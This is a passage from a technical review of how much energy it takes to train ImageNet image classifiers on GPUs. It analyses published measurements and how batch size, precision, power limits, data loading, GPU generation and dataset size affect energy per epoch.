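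The low training speed of ViT-B/16 suggests that the run included frequent validation. If the run included only training, the two GPUs averaged about 1.2 TFLOPS, or 6% of their combined 32-bit peak. If it also included validation after every epoch, they averaged 3.3 TFLOPS, or 16%, which is still slow but less surprising for a model made mostly of large matrix products.

This uncertainty makes it risky to scale the results up to the full dataset. ImageNet-1K has 128 times as many training images, so multiplying the measured energy by 128 gives 9.7 kWh per epoch for ViT-B/16. If 63% of the measured energy went on validation, the estimate falls to about 3.7 kWh, because the validation set doesn't grow with the training set.

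A bigger problem is that the accuracy figures are too high to have come from training on ten images per class. Cortes and colleagues report that the correct label was among the model's top five guesses for 97.15% of images with EfficientNet-B0 and 94.82% with MobileNetV3-Small. The versions of these models in torchvision, PyTorch's standard collection of image models, reach only about 93.5% and 87.4% after training on all 1.28 million images, over a thousand per class. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on 1% of ImageNet, about 13 images per class, gets a little under 50%.

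The most likely explanation is that the models had already seen the test images. The test images may have been the training images, or the models may have started from weights trained on ImageNet. The first possibility would also fit the low scores of ViT-B/32 (41.49%) and ViT-B/16 (29.65%), since these models may not have had time to memorise 10,000 images in 40 epochs. Cortes and colleagues instead attribute the low scores to the transformers' need for more data. If the test images weren't the official 50,000, the estimate of how much energy went to validation as a share of the total would also change.

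Their explanation for ConvNeXt-T's long training time is also doubtful. They blame the P100's memory bandwidth of 732 billion bytes per second, less than half the A100's, and suggest that the penalty will be smaller on newer GPUs. But the P100 also calculates much more slowly than the A100. Its 32-bit peak is 10.6 TFLOPS, which puts its ridge point at only about 14 operations per byte. ConvNeXt-T's depthwise filter has an intensity of about 12 with 32-bit numbers, so memory bandwidth should slow it only slightly. Yet the GPUs ran at under 4% of their peak, even counting the validation after every epoch.

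Image loading can't explain it either. All seven models used the same images, and MobileNetV3-Small's whole run took 3,847 seconds, so loading took at most a tenth of ConvNeXt-T's time. ConvNeXt-T also trained twice as fast as DeiT-B on the RTX 2080 Ti, which has a higher ridge point than the P100. An inefficient software routine for large depthwise filters on the older P100 seems more likely, though only a profile showing how long each operation took could confirm it.

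The energy readings don't depend on the accuracy figures, because a GPU does the same arithmetic whether or not the model learns anything. Each model was run only once, but run-to-run variation could not explain the large differences in energy. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that, on these GPUs and with this software, ConvNeXt-T used about three times as much energy as ViT-B/32 at equal FLOPs. The ranking by accuracy, the recommendation of EfficientNet-B0 as the best compromise and any figure for energy per training image are unreliable. MobileNetV3-Small's 0.137 kWh may reflect the machine's image loading more than the model.

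### How well FLOPs and parameter counts predict energy

Seven models are too few to judge a predictor. *Measuring the Energy Consumption and Efficiency of Deep Neural Networks* (Tripp, Perr-Sauer et al., 2024) reports energy measurements from 63,527 training runs on a supercomputer, taken with power meters built into each machine. The networks were all fully connected, meaning that every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. None of the 13 datasets was ImageNet, and most were small tables of numbers.

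On machines with two V100 GPUs, energy per example barely changed until a network had about a million weights, and then rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights. A million weights take up about 4 MB, and the V100 has a 6 MB cache, a small store of fast memory on the chip. Tripp and colleagues conclude that energy rises once the network no longer fits in the cache. They also found that the smallest network able to reach a given loss usually did not take the least energy to train. Larger networks needed fewer epochs, and those that just filled the cache or slightly overflowed it used the least energy.

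Fixed overhead probably explains part of the flat stretch. The machines drew 374 watts when idle, and a tiny network can't keep two GPUs busy. The formula that Tripp and colleagues fitted to their data predicts the energy of GPU runs to within about 3% on average, but its coefficients don't correspond to physical energy use. One is 890 joules per billion operations. A V100 running at its rated 250 watts would take more than three seconds to use that much energy, but it can do a billion operations in under a millisecond.

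The advice to match a network's size to the cache doesn't directly apply to most ImageNet models, which are much larger. ResNet-50, for example, has about 25 million weights, which take up around 100 MB. The broader finding that halving the number of weights or operations doesn't necessarily halve the energy still applies.

The best evidence on the energy use of ImageNet models comes from measurements of inference rather than training. In *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2024) measured the inference energy of 1,200 trained classifiers on an A100 and an H100, following the procedure they had developed for NVIDIA's power sensors. They increased the batch size for each model to find its most efficient setting, and used random numbers as images so that loading couldn't slow the GPU.

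| Predictor | Correlation with energy per image |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.66 |
| FLOPs | 0.87 |
| Number of activations | 0.90 |

Activations are the values that a network's layers pass to each other. Their number roughly measures memory traffic, so it makes sense that it predicts energy slightly better than FLOPs do. The number of weights is the worst predictor of the three because a convolution uses the same weight at many positions, and each use takes energy.

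A high correlation still allows large errors for individual models. Some researchers estimate energy by dividing a model's FLOPs by the GPU's peak rate and multiplying by the GPU's rated power. Yang and colleagues found that this underestimated energy by a factor of about three on average and nearly 40 in the worst cases. The method assumes the GPU always calculates at its peak rate, but in Yu and colleagues' training test, ConvNeXt-T reached about 10% of the A100's peak for the number format they used, and ResNet-50 about 15%.

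In Fischer's tests on an RTX 4090, larger classifiers generally drew more power, but DenseNet-201 and NASNetMobile drew less than expected for their number of weights.

### Accuracy per kilowatt-hour

Dividing a model's accuracy by its energy use is a poor way to compare models because it rewards bad ones. Yang and colleagues give the example of a program that labels every image "goldfish". It is right 0.1% of the time on ImageNet-1K and uses almost no energy, so it gets an excellent score. They suggest setting a minimum accuracy and ranking only the models that reach it.

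Comparing architectures by the accuracy gained from extra energy is often more useful than comparing their energy per epoch alone. Liu and colleagues trained both ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T for 300 epochs, reaching 78.8% and 82.1% accuracy. If both models draw 400 watts on an A100 and train at the speeds Yu and colleagues measured, ResNet-50 uses 44 kWh and ConvNeXt-T uses 74 kWh. ConvNeXt-T therefore gains 3.3 percentage points for an extra 30 kWh, or 0.11 points per kWh, compared with an average of 1.8 points per kWh for ResNet-50's 78.8%.

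The result is sensitive to the assumed power. If ConvNeXt-T drew 320 watts because memory access limited its speed, it would use 59 kWh. The extra accuracy would then require half as much additional energy, so it is worth measuring the power of both models before making this calculation.

Yang and colleagues found the same diminishing returns when running trained models. Among the most efficient models, the first tenfold increase in energy per image raised accuracy from 40% to 80%. The next tenfold increase added about 7 points, and the one after that added about 3.

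Another approach is to plot accuracy against resource use and discard every model that another model beats on both. *Which Transformer to Favor* (Nauen, Palacio and colleagues, 2023) does this for more than 45 transformers, using four measures of speed and memory. Nauen and colleagues trained all the models with the same procedure, because published results usually differ in training as well as architecture. Most of these designs were meant to be more efficient than the original ViT, yet ViT stayed among the best on three of the four measures. The study didn't measure energy, but its result is another reason not to choose a model by its FLOP count.

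### Why rankings change with hardware

New GPUs rarely improve calculation speed and memory bandwidth by the same factor. The table gives peak calculation rates and memory bandwidths from NVIDIA and, for the last two GPUs, from Modal, a cloud-computing company.

| GPU and number format | Peak rate | Memory bandwidth | Ridge point |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100, 32-bit | 10.6 TFLOPS | 0.73 TB/s | 14 |
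| A100 (40 GB), 32-bit without tensor cores | 19.5 TFLOPS | 1.555 TB/s | 13 |
| A100 (40 GB), TF32 | 156 TFLOPS | 1.555 TB/s | 100 |
| A100 (40 GB), 16-bit | 312 TFLOPS | 1.555 TB/s | 201 |
| H100, 16-bit | 989 TFLOPS | 3.35 TB/s | 295 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2,250 TFLOPS | 8 TB/s | 281 |

TF32 is a shortened number format that lets the tensor cores work on 32-bit data. Switching it on raises the A100's peak arithmetic rate eightfold but leaves memory bandwidth unchanged. A ViT's matrix products can therefore run much faster, while a depthwise filter already limited by memory bandwidth does not speed up. From the A100 to the H100, the 16-bit peak rate triples but bandwidth only about doubles, which again favours models with large matrix products. The B200 improves both by similar factors, so it should change the relative speed of these models much less.

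A faster GPU can shorten training without saving much energy. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that training FourCastNet, a weather-forecasting model, took 140 hours and 120.7 kWh on four A100s, and 105 hours and 115.6 kWh on four H100s. The H100s took 25% less time but used only 4% less energy because they drew more power. The savings for an image classifier could be larger or smaller, depending on how much of its training time is spent on arithmetic.

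A network that is faster on a desktop GPU can be slower on a smaller device. When Nottebaum and colleagues ran one image at a time on a desktop GPU, a depthwise network with 42 million multiply-and-add pairs took 0.24 milliseconds and an ordinary one with 463 million took 0.78 milliseconds. On a Jetson TX2, a small computer for robots and cameras, the depthwise network took 3.55 milliseconds and the ordinary one 1.83 milliseconds. They attribute the difference to the desktop GPU's higher memory bandwidth.

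How much faster one architecture runs than another can depend on the software as well as the GPU. Liu and colleagues ran trained ConvNeXts on an A100 using TF32 and a memory layout called "channels last", which stores all the channels of one position together. The ConvNeXts were up to 49% faster than Swins with similar FLOP counts, a much larger advantage than on the V100. Both the GPU and the software settings had changed, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

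Yang and colleagues' data separate the effect of the GPU from that of the software. With ordinary PyTorch on both GPUs, the 1,200 models' energy figures on the A100 and the H100 had a correlation of 0.99. On the A100 alone, the correlation between PyTorch and TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for speeding up trained models, was only 0.86. A comparison of the energy used to run trained models on an A100 should therefore hold up well on an H100 with the same software, but less well on the same A100 with different software.

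## How training settings and hardware change energy per epoch

The energy used to train the same ResNet-50 on the same kind of GPU can differ by a factor of two or more depending on the settings. Lowering the GPU's power limit is the safest way to save energy because it doesn't change what the GPU calculates, though it slows training. In tests, it cut the GPU's energy use by a quarter to a third. Larger batches, lower precision and smaller images can save more, but they can also affect accuracy, and they help little while the GPU is waiting for images.

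### Batch size

Some of the work in a training step doesn't depend on the batch size. The computer has to launch each operation on the GPU, and the GPU has to read and update every weight. A larger batch spreads this work over more images and uses more of the GPU's circuits at once.

*Performance and Power* (John, Nassyr and colleagues) used the CARAML benchmarks to train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with several kinds of accelerator. On one H100, doubling the batch size from 16 to 32 images lengthened each step by only 36%, from 10.8 to 14.8 milliseconds. Throughput rose from 1,479 images per second at a batch size of 16 to 3,969 at 256, but increasing the batch size to 2,048 added only another 10%.

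Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) report a much larger effect in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*. They trained a ResNet-152 for 200 epochs at two batch sizes on a server with eight H100s and measured the whole server's power draw.

| Batch size | Time | Median power | Energy | GPU utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 26.8 hours | 4.68 kW | 123 kWh | 36% |
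| 4,096 | 5.3 hours | 6.26 kW | 30 kWh | 77% |

With the larger batch, the server drew a third more power but finished in a fifth of the time, so it used about a quarter of the energy.

This result probably doesn't carry over to ImageNet. It came from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. At the smaller batch size, the eight H100s together processed only 104 images per second, while Wilson and colleagues' single A100 processed 525 full-size images per second with a ResNet-50. A ResNet-152 needs about three times as much arithmetic for an image of the same size, which is far too little to explain the gap. If each step consists of a fixed delay plus a constant time per image, the delay in these two runs was about 4.5 seconds per step, caused by something other than arithmetic. The larger batch saved energy mainly by incurring that delay less often. A well-tuned ImageNet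 run has no such delay, so a larger batch wouldn't save energy this way.

The fourfold saving is for an equal number of epochs, which may not mean equal accuracy. Latif and colleagues don't report accuracy, and although both runs started with the same learning rate, the one with the larger batch updated its weights only an eighth as often.

On ImageNet, very large batches reduce accuracy. In *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training*, a ResNet-50 misclassified about 28% of validation images at batch sizes up to 8,192, but 42% at 65,536.

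A larger batch can reduce the energy per epoch and still increase the total if the model then needs more epochs. *Zeus* (You, Chung and Chowdhury, 2022) avoids this problem by measuring the energy needed to reach a target accuracy. It tests six models for images, language, speech and recommendations on a V100 GPU. Choosing the best batch size saved between 3.4% and 65.0% of the energy used with the default. The best size was not always the largest that fitted in memory.

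### Precision

Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the data the GPU moves and lets it use its fastest matrix circuits. In mixed-precision training, the GPU does most of the arithmetic in 16 bits but keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, because rounding to 16 bits could erase small updates.

TF32 does not speed up a layer limited by memory bandwidth, but 16-bit numbers can make it up to twice as fast. Either format can give a much larger speedup when a layer is limited by arithmetic.

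Makin and Maliakkal (2025), in *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware–Software Co-Design*, cite speed-ups of two to three times from mixed precision, though their paper is a review and reports no new measurements. Energy use falls by less than training time if the GPU draws more power. For example, if a GPU trains twice as fast but draws 400 watts instead of 300, it uses a third less energy per image.

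Comparing two A100 runs gives a rough idea of how much precision and software together can affect energy use. In *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training*, one A100 used 17.6 kWh over 100 epochs of ResNet-50, or 0.176 kWh per epoch. John and colleagues' A100 processed 2,088 images per second with mixed precision. At that speed an epoch takes a little over ten minutes, and a GPU rated at 400 watts would use at most about 0.068 kWh, 2.6 times less than in the first run. Besides precision, the difference could also come from the compiler John and colleagues used to optimize the GPU's operations, or from slow image loading in the first run.

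Lower precision also saves memory. John and colleagues could fit 512 images per batch on a 40 GB A100, while the limit in the other study was 256.

An input-bound run gains almost nothing from lower precision.

### Image size

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in an image, so the amount of computation is proportional to the number of pixels. Reducing the images from 224 by 224 pixels to 160 by 160 roughly halves the computation.

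In a vision transformer, part of the work grows faster than the number of pixels. If an image has N patches and the model describes each with d numbers, one layer needs about this many multiplications:

12Nd² + 2N²d

The first term covers the matrix products that the layer applies to each patch separately, and the second covers attention. For ViT-Base, d is 768, and attention accounts for about 4% of the total at 224 pixels.

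| Image width and height | Patches in ViT-Base | Arithmetic, convolutional network | Arithmetic, ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 pixels | 100 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 224 pixels | 196 | 1 | 1 |
| 384 pixels | 576 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 1,024 pixels | 4,096 | 20.9 | 37.9 |

The two kinds of network therefore scale almost alike at the image sizes people normally use for ImageNet, and the difference becomes large only for much bigger images.

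Energy should roughly follow these ratios when only the image size changes. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Sustainability Analysis of Deep Neural Network*, found a roughly linear relationship between arithmetic and training energy across about 20 classifiers, but the P100 measurements showed that two architectures can depart widely from it. The relationship is more likely to hold when images are resized for a single architecture, because resizing changes the work in most layers by the same factor.

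The rule fails when the GPU is underused. Latif and colleagues' server used 44 joules per tiny CIFAR-10 image at the smaller batch size, about 40 times what Wilson and colleagues measured per ImageNet image. Small images can also make a run input-bound. If halving the pixels doubles the GPU's speed, the CPU has to decode twice as many full-size JPEGs per second to keep up.

### Data loading

Faster GPUs need faster image loading. An average ImageNet file is about 108 kilobytes, so an H100 training at 4,382 images per second must read about 470 megabytes per second. John and colleagues' four H100s together reached 17,073 images per second, which requires reading 1.8 gigabytes per second.

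Long waits for each batch are one sign that a run is input-bound. Another is that an epoch takes just as long after a change that should reduce GPU time, such as switching to a lighter model. The fix depends on whether reading or decoding the images is too slow.

**Caching** keeps the files in main memory after the first epoch, so the computer doesn't have to read them from the drive again. It needs about 140 GB for ImageNet-1K, and the images still have to be decoded every epoch. John and colleagues compared two machines with GH200 chips. The one with 480 GB of CPU memory for its single GPU trained at 6,330 images per second, and the one with 120 GB per GPU trained at 5,762. The researchers suggest that the extra memory allowed faster loading, although the machines also differed in other ways.

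Shrinking the images in advance reduces the work of reading and decoding them. Ridnik and colleagues' cleaned ImageNet-21K uses about 20 kilobytes per image. At that size, ImageNet-1K would need 26 GB and would fit in the memory of a cloud machine with 61 GB. But the shrunken files have less detail, so they may not suit training at larger image sizes.

**Prepared formats** such as FFCV store the images in a file designed for fast reading, and can store some or all of them uncompressed. An uncompressed image of 256 by 256 pixels takes 197 kB, so the whole training set would take 252 GB. Storing the images uncompressed removes the decoding but nearly doubles the amount of data to read, so it helps only if the drive is fast or the machine has plenty of memory.

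Decoding images on the GPU helps when the CPU is the bottleneck. But it takes some of the GPU's time, so it can slow down a model that already keeps the GPU busy.

Faster data loading could have cut the energy used by Wilson and colleagues' ResNet-50 by roughly 20%, from 0.39 to 0.31 kWh per epoch. This estimate assumes that the model would have run as fast on the full dataset as on the smaller one, at the same average power. The real saving would be smaller, because a GPU that waits less draws more power.

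### Power limits

A GPU normally runs as fast as its power limit allows. An administrator can set a lower limit with nvidia-smi, and the GPU then reduces its clock frequency and voltage to stay within it. A slide in Fröning, Barley and Gausepohl (2026), in *From Picojoules to Gigawatt-Hours*, gives the usual formula for a chip's power:

P = a × f × C × V² + V × I

Here f is the clock frequency, V is the voltage, C is the capacitance of the circuits and a is the share of those circuits that switch in each cycle. The last term is leakage, where I is the current that flows even when nothing switches.

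Running at a higher frequency requires a higher voltage, so power rises faster than speed. Suppose a GPU draws 240 watts for switching and 60 watts for everything else. If it reduces its frequency by 20% and its voltage by 10%, the switching power falls to 240 × 0.8 × 0.9² = 156 watts. With the other 60 watts unchanged, the total is 216 watts. A job limited by arithmetic then takes 25% longer but uses 10% less energy. A job limited by memory bandwidth slows down less, so it saves more energy.

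At very low limits, energy rises again. The voltage can't fall much further, and the GPU draws its fixed power for longer.

Krzywaniak, Czarnul and Proficz (2022), in *GPU power capping for energy-performance trade-offs*, measured how GPU power limits affect energy use for six convolutional networks. They used artificial images of ImageNet size, so the measurements exclude loading images from a drive. They tested limits in steps of 5 watts, with five runs at each. The table compares the V100's default limit of 300 watts with the limit that used the least energy. Energy per image is their total for 100,000 images divided by 100,000.

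| Model | Energy per image at 300 W | Best limit | Energy per image at best limit | Change in energy | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.07 J | 150 W | 0.05 J | −25% | +14% |
| VGG-19 | 1.30 J | 150 W | 0.95 J | −27% | +34% |
| Inception v3 | 1.05 J | 170 W | 0.76 J | −28% | +19% |
| Inception v4 | 2.31 J | 150 W | 1.58 J | −32% | +30% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.70 J | 150 W | 0.48 J | −32% | +27% |
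| ResNet-152 | 1.87 J | 150 W | 1.25 J | −33% | +28% |

The V100's power limit can't be set below 150 watts, so five of the models may use even less energy at a lower limit. On a Quadro RTX 6000, where the limit can be set as low as 100 watts, energy use was lowest at 120 to 135 watts and rose below that.

A milder power limit saves less energy but slows training much less. With a 180-watt limit, training ResNet-50 on the V100 used 26% less energy and took 16% longer. With a 260-watt limit, it used 10% less energy and took 3% longer.

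Zeus, a system built by Jie You and colleagues, chooses the GPU's power limit automatically. It divides part of the first epoch into slices, tries a different limit in each, and measures power and throughput. The user sets how much weight to give energy relative to time, and Zeus uses the limit that best fits that weighting for the rest of the run. The trials waste little energy because the model keeps training during them.

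The power limit doesn't affect how many epochs the model needs, so Zeus can find the best limit separately for each batch size. Finding the best batch size takes longer because it requires complete training runs. Zeus therefore suits jobs that people run repeatedly, and it learns from each run. In tests on the V100 by You and colleagues, choosing the best power limit saved 3.0% to 31.5% of the energy, and optimizing both the limit and the batch size saved 23.8% to 74.7%.

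Newer GPUs show the same pattern. Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on an RTX 4070 at 23 power limits and found that it used the least energy at 170 watts. The fastest setting took 5% less time than that but used 25% more energy. Limits above 230 watts made no difference because the GPU never drew that much power. Only the ratios are usable, since the joules they report would mean the GPU averaged 10 watts or less.

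*AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) describes ResNet-50 training on data-centre GPUs, with random images already in the GPU's memory. The next table shows each power limit divided by the throughput, which is the most energy the GPU could have used per image if it stayed within the limit.

| Power limit | H100 throughput | H100 energy, at most | H200 throughput | H200 energy, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
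| 200 W | 843 images/s | 0.24 J | 651 images/s | 0.31 J |
| 300 W | 1,313 images/s | 0.23 J | 1,116 images/s | 0.27 J |
| 400 W | 1,426 images/s | 0.28 J | 1,619 images/s | 0.25 J |
| 500 W | 1,463 images/s | 0.34 J | 1,915 images/s | 0.26 J |
| 600 W | 1,475 images/s | 0.41 J | 2,061 images/s | 0.29 J |
| 700 W | 1,479 images/s | 0.47 J | 2,149 images/s | 0.33 J |

The study's power measurements also show that the H100 was most efficient with a 300-watt limit and the H200 with a 400-watt limit. The H100 gained almost no speed above 400 watts, so it probably drew less power than the higher limits allowed, which would make the real saving from lowering its limit smaller than the table suggests. Even so, a 400-watt limit reduces its speed by only 4%.

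The best power limit also depends on how much of the server is counted. The study added only 100 watts per server for everything except the GPUs, but Kocher and colleagues' four-GPU server drew about 800 watts that no sensor measured, or 200 watts per GPU. Adding 200 watts to each row of the table raises the H200's best limit from 400 to 500 watts, because a slower run keeps the rest of the server on for longer. A limit that minimises the GPU's energy is therefore usually a little too low to minimise the whole server's.

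### GPU generation

John and colleagues report speeds that show how much faster newer accelerators are, but many of their energy figures can't be right. The table lists each device's reported energy divided by its time for one epoch, at the batch size where it was fastest.

| Device | Throughput | Reported energy per epoch | Implied power | Rated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 2,088 images/s | 0.274 kWh | 1,610 W | 400 W |
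| NVIDIA H100, plug-in card | 3,601 images/s | 0.150 kWh | 1,520 W | 350 W |
| NVIDIA H100, server module | 4,382 images/s | 0.203 kWh | 2,500 W | 700 W |
| NVIDIA GH200 | 6,330 images/s | 0.196 kWh | 3,490 W | 700 W |
| AMD MI250 | 2,533 images/s | 0.089 kWh | 630 W | 560 W |
| Graphcore GC200 | 1,893 images/s | 0.032 kWh | 170 W | 300 W |

In most cases, the NVIDIA figures imply a power draw four to five times the GPU's rating, so they can't be the energy one GPU used in one epoch. John and colleagues' finding that the MI250 was the most efficient GPU at large batch sizes depends on these figures. The result for the Graphcore chip, a processor designed specifically for machine learning, is physically possible but leaves out almost an hour of preparation before training.

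Rated power gives a more reliable upper limit on energy per image. At rated power, the A100 (400 watts) would use 0.19 joules per image, the H100 plug-in card (350 watts) 0.10 joules, and the H100 server module (700 watts) 0.16 joules. The plug-in card is slower than the module, but its lower power rating probably keeps it close to its most efficient speed, as a power limit would.

Memory can affect training speed as much as the processor does. The H100 and H200 GPUs in *AI Application Benchmarking* have the same peak calculation rate, but the H200 has twice the memory bandwidth. At 700 watts, the H200 trained ResNet-50 45% faster than the H100 but ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, only 17% faster. This difference fits the roofline model. At 200 watts, the H100 was faster for both models, perhaps because the H200's memory left less power for its processor.

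Software can cancel out a hardware advantage. AMD's MI300X has more memory bandwidth than either NVIDIA GPU, yet at 700 watts it was slightly slower than the H100 on ResNet-50 and 35% slower on ViT-L/16. The study attributes this mostly to less mature software. Power limits below 400 watts did not work on the MI300X, so its results at those settings are unreliable.

### Number of GPUs

Training on several GPUs is faster but usually takes more energy, because the GPUs must exchange gradients and wait for the slowest one in every step. If n GPUs train S times as fast as one, total GPU time grows by a factor of n ÷ S. Energy grows by less, because a GPU draws less power while it waits.

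Splitting training across several GPUs loses the most efficiency when they share a small batch. In John and colleagues' tests, a single GH200 trained at 1,005 images per second with a batch of 16, while eight GH200s splitting a batch of 16 reached only 972. With a batch of 2,048, eight were 6.6 times as fast as one.

Giving every GPU a full batch avoids this loss but makes the total batch very large. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* reports runs with 256 images per GPU on up to 256 A100s. GPU energy for 100 epochs rose by only 15%, from 17.6 to 20.3 kWh. Most of the increase came beyond 32 GPUs, where accuracy also began to fall, so there was little reason to use more.

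The same study shows that using too few GPUs can also waste energy. Each server had four GPUs and two CPUs, and a job occupied both CPUs even if it used only one GPU. With one GPU, the CPUs used 18.9 kWh, more than the GPU did. With four GPUs, the run finished sooner and the CPUs used 6.7 kWh. The total for GPUs, CPUs and memory fell by 36%, from about 38.6 to 24.8 kWh.

The one-GPU total is 0.386 kWh per epoch, almost the same as the 0.394 kWh that Wilson and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50 on one A100. This supports the explanation that much of their figure was CPU energy. Their figure would therefore probably overstate the energy per epoch on a server whose GPUs are all in use.

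### Energy results from MLPerf

MLPerf is a set of industry benchmarks in which companies compete to train a model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible. The fixed target makes its energy results easier to compare than most. MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, announced the first energy results for training in *Congratulations to MLPerf Training on new benchmarks, results and power measurement* (2024), and *MLPerf Power* (2024) describes the standard measurement method.

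Firmus' *MLPerf® Training V4.0* gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet using one server with eight H100s and using eight such servers. The servers sit in tanks of cooling liquid, so they need no fans.

| | 8 H100s | 64 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 13.4 min | 2.6 min |
| Average power per server | 6.9 kW | 4.3 kW |
| Energy used by servers | 1.53 kWh | 1.47 kWh |
| Energy used by network | Not counted | 0.69 kWh |
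| Total | 1.53 kWh | 2.15 kWh |

Training with eight times as many GPUs was 5.2 times as fast, so total GPU time rose by 53%. The servers still used slightly less energy, because each drew much less power. Total energy use rose by 41% entirely because of the network equipment between the servers, whose energy use a GPU's sensor would not measure.

These runs also used far less energy per epoch than the other ResNet-50 results. Firmus doesn't give the number of epochs, but if the eight-GPU run took 40, one epoch used about 0.04 kWh for the whole server, a tenth of Wilson and colleagues' figure. Even if the run took only 20, one epoch would have used a fifth of their figure.

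However, few companies have published such figures. Genkina reports in *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* that Lenovo was the only company to submit power data in a later round.

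## How the size of the dataset changes time and energy

If a GPU's speed and power stay the same, an epoch on three-quarters of the images should take three-quarters of the time and energy. When Wilson and colleagues removed a quarter of ImageNet-1K, time and energy fell by almost exactly a quarter for one of their three models, but by much more for the other two. The extra saving probably came from how the machine read its files, so it is weak evidence of the benefit of using less data. A smaller dataset can also make the model less accurate, and choosing the images carefully enough to avoid this can take as much energy as a whole training run.

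### Fixed costs

Part of an epoch's energy doesn't depend on the number of training images:

energy per epoch = fixed energy + energy per image × training images

Removing a quarter of the training images saves slightly less than a quarter of the energy, because some of the work is fixed. Validation normally uses the same 50,000 images whatever the size of the training set, and start-up work, such as launching the processes that load images, also stays the same.

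The next table shows the effect of validating after every epoch. A validation image takes about a third as much time and energy as a training image if the GPU limits the speed, and about the same if image loading does.

| Training images | Share of the full set | Energy per epoch, GPU-limited | Energy per epoch, input-bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,281,167 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 960,875 | 75% | 75.3% | 75.9% |
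| 128,117 | 10% | 11.2% | 13.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 4.5% |

Fixed overhead hardly matters when a quarter of the images are missing, but it dominates on very small subsets. Measuring an epoch on 10,000 images and multiplying by 128 would overestimate the full epoch by a factor of 2.6 to 5.8. Similarly, a 30-second start-up delay adds about 1% to a 40-minute epoch, but it more than doubles the 24 seconds that 1% of the images would take.

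Fixed energy use, such as start-up, can also distort comparisons between models. Cortes and colleagues, who trained on 10,000 images, say their small subset biases the accuracy comparison but not the energy comparison. The energy comparison is unbiased only if the fixed part is the same share of every model's energy. If one model needs 1 unit of energy for training and another needs 4, and both need 1 more for start-up, the measured ratio is 5 to 2, or 2.5, while the true ratio for training is 4.

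Measuring two subset sizes largely corrects for the fixed energy use of each epoch. If an epoch on 100,000 images uses 0.035 kWh and one on 200,000 uses 0.065 kWh, each 100,000 images adds 0.030 kWh and the fixed part is 0.005 kWh. The estimate for the full dataset is then 0.389 kWh, whereas scaling up the smaller measurement alone would give 0.448 kWh. This estimate depends on the machine handling each image the same way at every dataset size, and Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't always so.

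### Training on three-quarters of ImageNet

Wilson and colleagues removed a random quarter of the training images and trained their three models again, with three runs of ten epochs each. The throughput and power in the table are calculated from their times and energies.

| Model | Time per epoch | Time saved | Energy per epoch | Energy saved | Images per second, full set → subset | Average power, full set → subset |
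|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 23.8 min | 32% | 0.1989 kWh | 29% | 607 → 673 | 477 → 501 W |
| ResNet-50 | 24.3 min | 40% | 0.2645 kWh | 33% | 525 → 659 | 581 → 653 W |
| Swin-T | 44.6 min | 24% | 0.5300 kWh | 24% | 364 → 359 | 716 → 713 W |

Using 25% fewer images can't by itself save more than 25% of the time or energy, because any fixed overhead makes the saving smaller. The two ResNets saved more than that, so they must also have used less time and energy per image. ResNet-50's throughput rose from 525 to 659 images per second, so its epoch took 0.75 × 525 ÷ 659 = 0.60 of the original time, a 40% saving. It saved less energy than time because its average power rose by 12%, as one would expect if the GPU spent less time waiting for images. Swin-T's speed and power barely changed.

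Wilson and colleagues conclude that dataset size, training time and energy are not interchangeable, and sensibly recommend that researchers measure and report time and energy directly. The GPU does the same arithmetic for an image whether the dataset is large or small, so the rest of the machine must account for the extra saving.

### Why the ResNets ran faster on the subset

File caching is one possible explanation. Wilson and colleagues used Berzelius, a Swedish computing cluster where a job with one A100 gets 128 GB of memory by default, according to NSC's *Berzelius Compute Node Guide*. The full training set takes up about 138 GB, too much to stay in memory between epochs, but three-quarters of it takes up about 104 GB and could fit.

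A small shortage of memory can cause a lot of rereading. Linux keeps files it has read in spare memory and, when it needs room, drops roughly the ones that have gone unused for longest. Training reads every file once per epoch in a new random order, so Linux often drops a file before training needs it again. If memory holds a share c of the dataset and the computer follows this rule strictly, the share of files it finds in memory is:

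c + (1 − c) × ln(1 − c)

The formula predicts that a cache with room for 80% of the files will supply only 48% of them, so the computer rereads about half the dataset from storage in every epoch. Real systems do somewhat better. With room for 35% of the files, the formula predicts that 93% of the data comes from storage, but Mohan and colleagues measured 85%. A perfect cache would have reduced this to 65%.

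But rereading slows training only if the storage is slow. At 525 images per second, the ResNet-50 needed about 57 MB per second, and the solid-state drives in one of Mohan and colleagues' servers could supply 530 MB per second. According to NAISS's *Berzelius Compute*, each Berzelius node has at least 15 TB of fast local drives and can also use the cluster's central storage. Caching is therefore a good explanation if the images were in central storage, but not if they were on a local drive. It also fails if the jobs ran on the cluster's larger nodes, which have 254 GB of RAM per GPU. Wilson and colleagues don't report the node type, the memory limit or the location of the files.

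Another possible cause is competition from other people's jobs, which share the central storage and may share the server. Mohan and colleagues ran eight training jobs at once on a server that could cache 35% of the dataset. Together the jobs read 884 GB per epoch, compared with 125 GB for a single job, and ResNet-18 training took twice as long.

ResNet-50 ran at nearly the same speed as ResNet-34 on the subset but was 14% slower on the full dataset. Caching alone does not explain this gap, because both models read the same files and should have been equally fast if file reading alone had determined their speed. Different amounts of competing traffic could have caused the gap, but traffic would also have had to be heavier during both models' full-dataset runs than during their subset runs, which would be a coincidence.

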